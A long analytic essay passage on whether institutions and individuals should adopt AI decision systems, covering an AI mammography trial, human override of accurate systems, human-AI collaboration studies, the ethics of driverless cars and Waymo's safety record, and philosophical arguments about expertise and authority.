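The best evidence on AI in cancer screening is a Swedish randomized trial with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

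| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support therefore raised detection without causing more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. The last row shows the trial's main outcome, the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. Some of these are cancers that screening missed, so a fall in their number would suggest that the extra detections were useful. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not increase these cancers by 20% or more, and the trial showed this.

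The Swedish trial, like the bail trial in Dane County, compared professionals who had a system with professionals who didn't, and here the system helped. At least for detection in a screening programme of this kind, the result supports the first two premises of the argument for adoption, that the system will do better than the baseline and that the gain will hold in use. It doesn't show how many deaths AI support would prevent.

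The trial also doesn't support screening by AI alone, because at least one radiologist was assigned to every mammogram. The software replaced the second reader in some cases and provided advice to the remaining readers. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from each role, or what a radiologist should do when her reading differs from the software's.

### Supervising a good system

Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge as a safeguard, but her review doesn't always improve the decisions. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A doctor reviews them and overturns a share *c* of the wrong verdicts and a share *s* of the right ones. She removes 50*c* errors and adds 950*s*, so her review reduces the total only if

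*c* > 19*s*

If the radiologist catches 40% of the system's errors, she still adds more errors than she removes if she overturns more than about 2% of its correct verdicts. If the system gets only 10 of 1,000 scans wrong, the share of errors she catches has to be more than 99 times the share of correct verdicts she overturns. This calculation treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up as equally bad. A hospital that thinks a missed cancer is much worse could accept more errors overall in order to miss fewer cancers.

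The better a system is, the more precise overrides must be and the harder its errors are to catch. Decades of research in aviation, shipping and industry have found that people who supervise a reliable machine come to assume it is working and stop checking. Experts and novices both do this, and training helps little. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour, and that people lose skills they no longer use. People tend to stay more alert when a machine fails often, but that alone is not a good reason to choose a worse diagnostic system.

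Telling doctors to be more sceptical is therefore a weak remedy, because they may then overturn more of the system's correct verdicts as well as more of its wrong ones.

Some researchers conclude that a hospital or court generally shouldn't use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. If the supervisor is likely to accept whatever the tool recommends, the tool is in effect making the decision and has to be good enough to make it alone. Once a tool is nearly perfect, complacency does little harm because there are few errors left to catch. But even a plainly imperfect tool can be useful if it draws on information that people lack and its faults keep them alert, although that alertness may fade as the tool improves.

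A system can be "significantly better than people" without being "nearly perfect", however. The eye-disease system beat both specialists but still misjudged about one patient in 18. In the earlier example, the doctor makes 200 errors in 1,000 diagnoses and the system makes 100. Even if she always deferred to the system, patients would suffer half as many errors as before, so insisting on near-perfection would leave them worse off. Requiring a system to be significantly better than people is easier to defend. The system may do worse in use than in testing, and doctors who have lost practice can't easily take over if it fails, so a hospital needs it to outperform its doctors by a clear margin.

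Another remedy is to divide the work, so that the system handles the parts it does very well and the doctor handles the rest, without supervising the system. She then has a real task to concentrate on, and she can't overrule the system's correct verdicts. This works only if the system is reliable enough at its part to go unsupervised.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A doctor with an AI system may do better than a doctor without one and still do worse than the system alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first result augmentation and uses the term synergy only when the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

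For the largest review so far, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. But the same team's 2024 review found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

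According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 review found that when the person was better than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Apparently, people can benefit from the advice of a weaker system, but they turn some of a stronger system's correct decisions into wrong ones. If that holds generally, the accuracy argument for keeping a human override weakens as systems improve.

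Recent trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which access to a chatbot made no significant difference for 50 doctors working through written cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) got better results from a custom chatbot that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5, a model that OpenAI has since surpassed.

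| Cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| General medicine, custom chatbot | 75% | 82–85% | About 90% |
| Kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Doctors who used the AI didn't beat the AI alone in any row, though the AI's lead in the second trial wasn't statistically significant. The scores aren't comparable between rows, because the first two trials graded the doctors' reasoning and the third counted how often the right diagnosis was among their top three.

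In the kidney trial, the main problem was that doctors deferred too little to the AI. Their first answer was wrong in 178 cases where the AI's suggestion was right, and they corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers they had right at first, they changed only one to a wrong answer after a mistaken suggestion. Doctors may still become complacent over months of daily use, which a short trial can't measure.

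These trials also give the AI an advantage because a written case contains the relevant facts, already selected and organised, so the doctor has little chance to know something the AI doesn't. In a clinic, somebody has to get the facts from the patient first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to clinic conditions. Doctors in its simulated consultations included the right diagnosis in their answers 65% of the time without AI and 75% with it. That supports using AI as an adviser, but is little evidence about whether it could run the consultation.

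The way people and AI work together also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the two divided the work, and found that people improved more when the AI explained its advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 review, suggests that explanations help mainly when people also learn whether the advice was right. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people got both explanations and this feedback, but worse than the better of the two when they got explanations without it. Because these comparisons are between different experiments, something other than the feedback may explain the results.

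A hospital could test when its doctors are right to overrule a diagnostic system by recording each disagreement, the doctor's reason for it and what the patient turned out to have. It could then allow overrides for the kinds of reason that have usually proved right, and require a second opinion for the rest. The hospital would have to follow up the patients whom doctors sent home against the system's advice. Otherwise it would not learn whether those doctors were right, just as a court does not learn what jailed defendants would have done if released.

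## From a good reason to a duty: the case of driverless cars

Philosophers have argued for a duty to adopt a decision system most directly in the case of driving. This is probably because someone who insists on driving when a safer driverless car is available puts strangers at risk, and pedestrians can't choose who drives towards them. A doctor who ignores a good diagnostic system also puts her own patient at risk, but the patient can at least ask for a second opinion.

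Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are less safe than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, they argue, it is wrong to drive yourself, and the law should forbid it. A human at the wheel would then be like a drunk robot among sober ones. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk anyone else's. The law now tolerates a lot of risk from drivers that lower speed limits would reduce, but Sparrow and Howard think the public accepts this only because people need to get around, and they cite the strong support for laws against drunk driving. They expect the change to begin in the courts, when someone injured by a human driver sues the driver for taking the wheel of a car that could have driven itself more safely.

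The argument is about cars that need no human supervision on ordinary roads. When people supervise any reliable machine, their attention tends to drift, and they then need anywhere from two seconds to more than thirty to grasp what is happening.

A small minority of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, which is a problem for this argument's conclusion that driving yourself becomes wrong at almost the same moment that selling driverless cars becomes acceptable. Sparrow and Howard partly recognize the problem. Suppose 100,000 people drive the same distance and have 100 fatal crashes, and the most reckless 10,000 have 60 of them. The other 90,000 have 40, or about 44 per 100,000 drivers. A driverless fleet that had 90 fatal crashes over the same total distance would be safer than the average driver but about twice as dangerous as the careful majority. A consequentialist would still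 want everyone to switch, since fewer people would die. A Kantian might object to endangering careful drivers for other people's benefit. Sparrow and Howard reply that governments should think about totals in matters of public health, and that engineers who can beat the average driver will soon beat the best one.

### The comparison with drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, set out four conditions under which driving yourself would become wrong:

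- driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones
- they cost about the same
- they are about as effective and reliable for the purposes people use cars for
- they put other people at less risk of death and injury

Their main premise is that if two ways of doing something are equally available, about as effective and about as burdensome, a person must not choose the one that puts others at significantly more risk. They think a slightly stronger version, which requires people to use the safer means even when it is modestly more burdensome, best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver could have taken a taxi or waited until he was sober, and nobody accepts the inconvenience as an excuse. It makes no difference, they add, that a sober driver is using the car as its maker intended.

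Some people would miss the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss, like giving up the pleasure of drinking before driving home, and point out that people could still drive on racetracks.

A critic could argue instead that drunk driving is wrong because it exceeds the level of risk that people sharing a road accept from one another, and that sober driving stays below that level even when safer cars are available. Bhargava and Berkey's explanation seems better when the safer option costs nothing extra. If two new cars have the same price and performance, and only one brakes automatically for pedestrians, it is hard to see what could justify buying the other.

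The critic has a better case when switching costs something. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5% higher risk as significant, and they don't define a modest cost. Suppose a ten-mile trip costs $5 more in a driverless car. In the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. If the rate for driverless cars were 0.20, taking one would avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of such a crash, so passengers together would pay $50 million for each crash they prevented. If the rate were 0.01, as Waymo reports for its own cars, they would pay $2.5 million. Passengers might have a duty to spend the $5 in the second case, but in the first, spending the money on safer crossings would probably save more people.

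### Risk to others and risk to oneself

Bhargava and Berkey base the duty to switch to driverless cars on the danger that drivers pose to other people. Their premise doesn't imply that riding a motorcycle is wrong merely because it is dangerous for the rider. A driver's own safety matters only as a possible excuse for endangering others. Someone may drive a large SUV, even though it is more dangerous to others than a small car, because she would be less safe in a small car among all the other SUVs. But she has no such excuse for driving a Hummer down a street full of pedestrians with few other vehicles. So nobody has a duty to use a driverless car unless it protects its passengers at least as well as an ordinary car.

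Risk to others is the better ground for a duty because the people exposed to it don't get to decide whether it is worth taking. A motorcyclist can decide that her enjoyment of the ride is worth the danger to herself, but a pedestrian endangered by someone else's driving has not agreed to the risk and gets none of the enjoyment. A patient can likewise refuse a more accurate diagnosis for her own reasons, whatever her doctor's duties are, although she has less freedom to refuse if her disease is infectious. A predicted gain that goes only to the people who choose a system is a good reason to offer it to them, but only a gain to third parties, or something like it, can justify requiring them to use it.

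### The comparison with vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey also argue that once their conditions hold, the state may ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads. They compare this with mandatory vaccination. An unvaccinated person can infect others, and protecting a whole population from the most contagious viruses requires vaccinating more than 90–95% of it. Driverless cars should also become safer as they become more common, because they can share information and coordinate. Bhargava and Berkey cite European Commission estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On those figures, each extra percentage point saves about 110 lives a year up to 10%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%.

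Human drivers are hard for software to predict, which Sparrow and Howard give as another reason to expect this pattern. Human drivers may also learn to cut in front of cars that always give way. But pedestrians may learn to step in front of those cars too, and a ban on human driving wouldn't stop them.

Mandatory vaccination is controversial, but Bhargava and Berkey think a ban on new ordinary cars would be easier to defend because it would not force anyone to have an injection. Vaccines also carry small risks of their own, whereas passengers in driverless cars face "simply reduced risks of the same kind" as drivers do now. This last point is doubtful. The injuries may be of the same kind, but software makes mistakes that few human drivers would make, and those mistakes can endanger different people.

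### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes involving serious injury or death were 95% less common, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common. The pedestrian figure is the most relevant to a duty based on risk to others. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

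The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, for passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because crash risk varies by street, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters.

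The comparison group includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars. That makes sense for estimating the effect of replacing average human driving with Waymo's cars, but a sober, attentive driver needs to know how the cars compare with her. The gap is wide enough to suggest that they are safer than she is too. Suppose the most reckless drivers do a tenth of the driving and have half the injury crashes. The rest would have about 2.1 per million miles, still three times Waymo's rate. For the rest to match Waymo, the reckless group would have to have about 84% of the crashes. Newer cars don't close the gap either. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

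Waymo did the 271-million-mile analysis itself, but its crash reports are public, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Outside researchers have also checked Waymo's earlier record. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

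That is good support for Waymo's claim, with some gaps. The mileage still came from Waymo, because no national rule makes companies report it. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. The sample also included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, so the evidence about risk to people outside cars comes mostly from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or new locations.

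It is too early to compare Waymo's rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. The figures in *Rise of the machines* imply that human drivers in these areas have about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, or six over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet with half the risk would have three on average, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough and doesn't report deaths separately. A simple count of deaths could also mislead. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

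### The freeway ban

These comparisons don't cover freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little to draw conclusions. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident that week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to stop them driving into roadworks.

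On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

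Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. California's ban is not a good example of this, because it responded to a repeated fault in one setting and left Waymo free to operate on city streets, where its record is good. Sparrow and Howard point out that cars running the same software in effect have the same driver. The police can deal with a person who drives into a closed lane, but if a Waymo does it, every other Waymo might do the same.

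Driverless cars could be safer on freeways overall but more dangerous for road workers. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would kill ten motorists and one road worker, while driverless cars would kill four motorists and three road workers. Switching would cut total deaths from eleven to seven but triple deaths among road workers. The lower total is a reason to switch, but road workers could still object that nobody chose what was best for them. People could make the same objection to a benefits system that makes fewer errors overall but misjudges some people who were previously judged correctly.

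As a third option, the company may be able to route its cars around roadworks and leave those stretches to human drivers. Deaths would then fall to five, and the road workers would be no worse off than before. Under Bhargava and Berkey's premise, the company would have to do this if it could, because a slower route is a modest burden. If it knows about the fault and could avoid the danger this way but doesn't, it wrongs the road workers however good its overall record is. A complete freeway ban is harder to justify in this example, because it brings deaths back up to eleven. A ban makes more sense if the company has no reliable way to avoid roadworks, or if nobody knows whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. California faced at least the second problem.

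A new kind of mistake doesn't necessarily wrong the people it endangers. Human drivers hit road workers too, and road workers also walk and drive around the city. If driverless cars make a worker safer over the whole year, she has little reason to object to introducing them, even if some of the remaining danger is unfamiliar. She can still object to a fault the company has known about for six months.

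### May sell, should switch, may ban, must ban

Suppose Waymo fixes the fault and its cars prove as safe on freeways as on city streets. Companies might then be permitted to sell driverless cars or rides, individuals might have a duty to use them, and the state might be permitted or even obliged to ban human driving. Each of these conclusions needs its own argument.

Permission to sell driverless cars requires the least. The cars must not put third parties at unreasonable risk, passengers must have honest information about the risk to themselves, and a regulator must be able to take the cars off the road. The cars don't have to be affordable for everyone or nearly perfect. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The present evidence supports letting Waymo operate on the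 kinds of city street where it has a driving record, but not giving every company the same permission.

Whether someone should switch to a driverless car depends on how much switching would cost her. Bhargava and Berkey apply this test trip by trip, so someone who already owns an ordinary car may be free to drive it for years. But if she bought it when a driverless car would have cost no more, she can't use the money she has spent as an excuse.

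Their argument covers only cars that can drive themselves anywhere, so it doesn't yet give anyone a duty to use Waymo. Their premise seems to apply more widely, though. A passenger in San Francisco may be able to choose between a human-driven taxi and a Waymo at the same price, with the same wait. If the Waymo is significantly safer for other people, then by that premise, she should take it. The first people with a duty to switch could therefore be taxi passengers rather than car owners. This conclusion still needs a comparison between Waymo and professional drivers, for whom Waymo says there are no suitable public data. The taxi driver's lost income may also matter, but the premise covers only burdens on the person choosing.

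The premise also applies to public transport. Bhargava and Berkey say that using it would significantly reduce the risk many people impose on others, but that it is often too slow, crowded or inflexible to be a comparable alternative. Where a train is as cheap and convenient, driving is already hard to defend on their view, and taking a driverless car might be too. Some people might also switch from trains to driverless cars. But driverless vehicles could also serve as minibuses that take people to the station, which Sparrow and Howard think could be one of the technology's greatest benefits.

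Before banning human driving, the state would have to consider the burdens on everyone, including people who have little money and live far from a bus route. Bhargava and Berkey reject an immediate ban for this reason. They would apply the ban to new cars first and let people keep buying used ones. They would also use tax credits, extra taxes on ordinary cars, or buybacks while driverless cars were still more expensive. Sparrow and Howard note that the average American car is more than 11 years old. They expect laws that require new cars to have no manual option, or that forbid people to drive manually if their car can drive itself.

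The value of driving also matters more in deciding on a ban than in one person's choice about one trip, because a ban would take driving away from everyone. Sparrow and Howard describe driving as a way for people to exercise agency and express their personality, and a racetrack is a poor substitute for the freedom to drive across the country. A ban could still be justified if it saved thousands of lives a year, but the loss would be more than modest. A ban would also make people dependent on whichever companies could supply safe cars, and so far only one company has a long public record.

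An obligation to ban human driving is even harder to justify, because the state would have to show that no milder policy would achieve most of the benefit. Bhargava and Berkey claim only that a ban on new ordinary cars would be justified, and they would accept a slower transition if the money could do more for road safety elsewhere. Sparrow and Howard say that human driving should be illegal, though they doubt that governments could get enough public support to ban it outright.

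They also consider why the public has never demanded speed limiters, which are available now and would save many lives. They answer that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while a driverless car frees them from a chore. That may explain how people will vote, but not why a state that is free to leave speed limiters optional would be obliged to ban human driving. Anyone who thinks the state has that obligation should probably already want speed limiters to be compulsory.

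## Does deciding better give a right to decide?

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that being better at a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it. In their example, you are a careful investor with an excellent record, while your friend bets on risky shares and spends on impulse. You care about her, and you would manage her money better than she does. You may advise her, but you may not take over her bank account, however confident you are of the results. The same applies to minor skills, such as picking the fastest queue in a supermarket.

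The case bears on the fifth premise of the argument for adoption, that the adopter is entitled to decide this way. Unlike you, a benefits office with an accurate decision system already has the job of deciding claims. But it didn't get that job by being accurate, and buying a more accurate system doesn't obviously give it a right to decide anything new.

### The expert and the boss

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing best to being in charge. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he compared it to arguing, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule."

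The argument lacks a premise, such as that whoever knows best what should be done may make laws and enforce them. Estlund tests this premise on religion. If it were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by settling whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to settle it. That can't be right, and the argument is no better if we replace Catholics with economists or the most accurate algorithm.

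Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, agrees that patients should defer to doctors, but thinks that a doctor's right to treat someone comes mainly from the patient's consent. A skilled surgeon who operates on a person who has refused does wrong even if the operation succeeds. On this view, medicine doesn't show that deciding better gives a right to decide, even though nobody would hold a vote on a life-or-death treatment.

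Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for something else that could justify its power. He argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. If someone rejects a justification because he is vicious, or because he thinks his race should rule the others, his view doesn't qualify and his objection has no moral weight. But a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund argues, it doesn't follow that Catholic doctrine can justify coercing atheists. An expert's claim to rule can therefore fail even when the expert does know best, because reasonable people may doubt that he does. Estlund suspects that any claim that some citizens know better than others would fail this test.

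A benefits office might have a better case, depending on what it claims. If it claims that its system misapplies the eligibility rules less often than its caseworkers do, it isn't ranking any citizen's political judgment above another's, and it can publish the tests behind the claim. Claiming that the system can identify who deserves support is much closer to the economists' claim. So is claiming to know the right cut-off, since reasonable people will disagree about that whatever the error rates are.

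### Is the acceptability requirement too strong?

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports several problems with requirements like Estlund's. It is unclear whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and disqualified views. It is also unclear whether such a requirement blocks every argument for epistocracy, rule by those who know best. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, one of the critics Viehoff cites, argues that it doesn't block them all.

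Lippert-Rasmussen gives a more modest reason to doubt that expertise always warrants power. The available options may depend on who is choosing, and an ordinary person's second-best choice from a good set can be better than an expert's best choice from a worse one. For example, claimants might tell a caseworker about an illness they would not enter in an online form. The caseworker could then offer help that was not among the software's options.

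Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, criticizes Estlund's treatment of John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education improves political judgment, but argues that educated people may also tend to have other traits that damage their judgment, perhaps by more than education improves it. On his view, Mill's proposal fails if a reasonable person could believe this, even if nobody has proved it.

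Mulligan replies that an objection is unsound if it would rule out every plausible form of government. A reasonable person could also believe that voters in general have biases that outweigh the benefits of democracy, so Estlund's objection would rule out democracy as well as Mill's proposal. Mulligan concludes that public reason, the tradition Estlund works in, sets too low a standard for what counts as a reasonable objection.

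He seems right that suspicion can't be enough. A claimant might suspect that the office's system is accurate overall but harsh on people with psychiatric conditions. She might suspect the same of the caseworkers, and if suspicion ruled out both, nobody could decide her claim. But the office can check by counting the errors that the system and the caseworkers each make for that group. If the office could have tested an objection and didn't, that objection deserves more weight than one that would apply to any decision-maker.

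Even if Estlund's requirement fails, anyone who argues from expertise to power still has to explain why deciding more accurately gives a right to decide.

### Authority as a service

The best-known proposal comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who restated it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Raz asks how one person could ever have a duty to submit to another's will. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what they already have reason to do. It has four parts:

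- **The dependence thesis.** An authority should base its directives (its orders and rules) mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **The pre-emption thesis.** A directive replaces those reasons in deciding what to do. People shouldn't add it to the pile and weigh everything again.
- **The normal justification thesis.** The normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by trying to follow her directives than by trying to follow the reasons directly.
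- **The independence condition.** The matter must be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for yourself.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, shows how the parts fit together through the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may not care about toys, but she wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed than she is to judge what that takes. Because the board has already considered the reasons for and against the ban, she should treat the matter as closed, as the parties to a lawsuit do after the verdict. The ban gives her a reason to leave her inflatable slide at home and a reason not to act on her liking for slides. Raz calls the second kind of reason exclusionary.

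Raz uses medicines to illustrate the limits of authority. The law on drug safety can have authority over him because experts know more than he does about which drugs are dangerous. It would lose that authority if it served the drug companies' interests instead of the public's. But he may well have to decide for himself whether to undergo a treatment.

Raz gives several reasons why deciding for oneself can matter more than deciding correctly. Parents let children make mistakes so that they learn to manage alone. In many cultures a marriage counts as the couple's own only if they chose each other. And people are not fully themselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of their decisions. He has no general objection to letting devices decide, though, and lists alarm clocks and speed limiters among the ordinary ways people get themselves to act on their reasons.

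The friend's-money example therefore doesn't refute Raz. He can say that people should normally manage their own finances, so the independence condition fails and you have no authority over your friend.

### Applying Raz's test to a benefits office

In the benefits office from earlier, caseworkers get 12% of claims wrong and the system gets 9% wrong. Suppose the system's outputs are binding. Caseworkers must follow them when deciding which claims to pay, and some claimants must attend training, report their earnings or repay money if the outputs require it. Raz's test compares an authority with the person it directs, so the answer can differ for caseworkers and claimants.

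A caseworker's job gives her reason to pay people who qualify and to refuse people who don't. The system satisfies the dependence thesis if its developer built it to apply the eligibility rules, but not if the developer built it to cut spending, however accurately it does so.

The system makes fewer errors than the average caseworker, so it also seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis, though this may vary with the kind of case. Suppose, as before, that the system does worse than caseworkers for claimants with psychiatric conditions and better for the rest. A typical caseworker should then follow the system for claimants without such a condition and rely on her own judgment for the others. A colleague who is more accurate than the system for both groups has no reason of this kind to follow it. The office may still want everyone to follow one rule, so that a claimant's result doesn't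 depend on which caseworker handles her file. That is a separate reason for obedience, based on coordination and fairness to claimants.

The independence condition is easy to meet here because the caseworker is deciding about other people's lives with public money, and getting the decision right matters far more than working it out herself. So all the conditions for pre-emption hold for most claims. In those cases, she should record the system's verdict instead of averaging it with her own reading of the file, because averaging would count the same evidence twice.

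Much less of this carries over to claimants. A refusal changes what a claimant has to live on, which is power over her, but it isn't authority because it doesn't direct her to do anything. An order to attend a training course does direct her, and under the dependence thesis the system should base that order on her own reasons, such as her need for a job, and not on the office's wish to reduce its caseload.

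She cannot tell from the 9% error rate whether to go, because it measures only how well the system sorts claims. The test in the normal justification thesis is whether she would do better by her own reasons if she followed the system's orders. If the system orders training for the people it predicts will claim longest, as the American programme for unemployed people did, the order fails this test, because those predictions were a poor guide to who benefited. The order could pass if a trial had shown that people like her found work sooner when they attended.

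Whether the independence condition holds depends on what the system orders. It probably fails if the system tells her which career to train for or whether to have surgery so that she can return to work. It holds if the system tells her to report her earnings or repay an overpayment, since she loses nothing important by letting the office work out the sum.

For claimants, repayment orders come closest to satisfying all of Raz's conditions. If the system calculates debts more reliably than a claimant does, she shouldn't withhold the money just because her own estimate is lower. But if she can see that the system has counted her sister's wages as hers, she knows about a mistake in this particular case, and it is much less clear that she should set that knowledge aside.

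### A reason to follow is not a right to command

Kenneth Himma thinks Raz's theory fails to establish an expert's authority even when the expert really does judge better. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, Himma (2007) considers a doctor who tells him to eat more fruit and vegetables. He should give her opinion great weight because she knows more about his health. But if doing so gives him all the benefit of her knowledge, he has no reason to give up his own judgment as well. Himma points to patients with serious illnesses who check their doctors' advice against the latest research.

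According to *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023), Raz replies that giving the expert extra weight helps only when it makes you agree with her. When you still disagree, you keep making mistakes at your own higher rate. This is correct if you know nothing relevant that the expert doesn't, unlike the doctor who knew about her patient's old scar. Himma accepts something close to this. He says that treating the expert's directives as final may be sensible when the gap in competence is large and second-guessing her is dangerous.

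Himma's other, deeper objection is that it may be rational for you to accept someone's orders even if she has no right to give them. Suppose, changing the friend's-money example, that your friend is managing an inheritance for a young child, and doing it badly. It now matters much more that someone gets the decisions right than that he makes them himself, so the independence condition no longer protects him. He probably ought to do whatever you recommend, but you still have no right to log in to the account and move the money. If a court appointed you in his place, you would have the right to manage the inheritance, but that right would come from the appointment.

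Raz's defenders could answer that a right to direct someone is different from a permission to seize control. Your friend may have a duty to follow your directions even if you have no right to enforce them. That reply seems fair, but it means that a predicted gain could justify issuing directions without justifying their enforcement. Public offices also stop payments and jail people.

It is also doubtful that your friend's duty is a duty to obey *you*. If he ignores your recommendations, he wrongs the child, but he doesn't have to answer to you as he would to an employer. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. The benefits of treating someone as an authority are a reason to treat her as one, but they don't make her one. A caseworker who ignores an accurate system may likewise wrong the claimant or break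 a promise to her employer, but it would be odd to say that she had wronged the software or its developer.

Many critics accept Raz's conditions as necessary but say that political authority also requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz examines whether consent or membership of a community could create that bond. Accuracy doesn't settle these questions, because they are about authorization.

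### Knowing whom to follow

An expert is useful only to people who can tell she is an expert. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, is unsure whether Raz's theory already requires people to believe reliably that an authority meets the theory's conditions. Placani reads Raz as holding that people must be able to know this, and gives three reasons to doubt that they can.

One of Placani's reasons is that Raz's main test may only justify acting *as if* an authority were legitimate. A defence lawyer can go along with her client's story during a trial without believing it, and a caseworker could go along with a system in the same way. Another is that a person may have no way of comparing the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it herself. Raz grants that this comparison may have no answer in some cases. The remaining reason is that what counts as the right decision can be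 too vague for anyone to tell whether following the authority has brought people closer to it.

These worries don't affect all uses of a decision system equally. If the legal test is whether someone earns under a certain amount, there is a right answer, and the office can publish how often the system reaches it. Caseworkers who follow the system on that evidence will make fewer errors, whatever they believe about its legitimacy. But if the law requires the office to help "the most deserving", a 9% error rate would have no clear meaning.

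Viehoff similarly argues that an expert's directives are supposed to make up for your own unreliability, and they can't do that if you are just as unreliable at identifying the expert. He concludes that you usually have to be considerably better at identifying the expert than at judging the original question.

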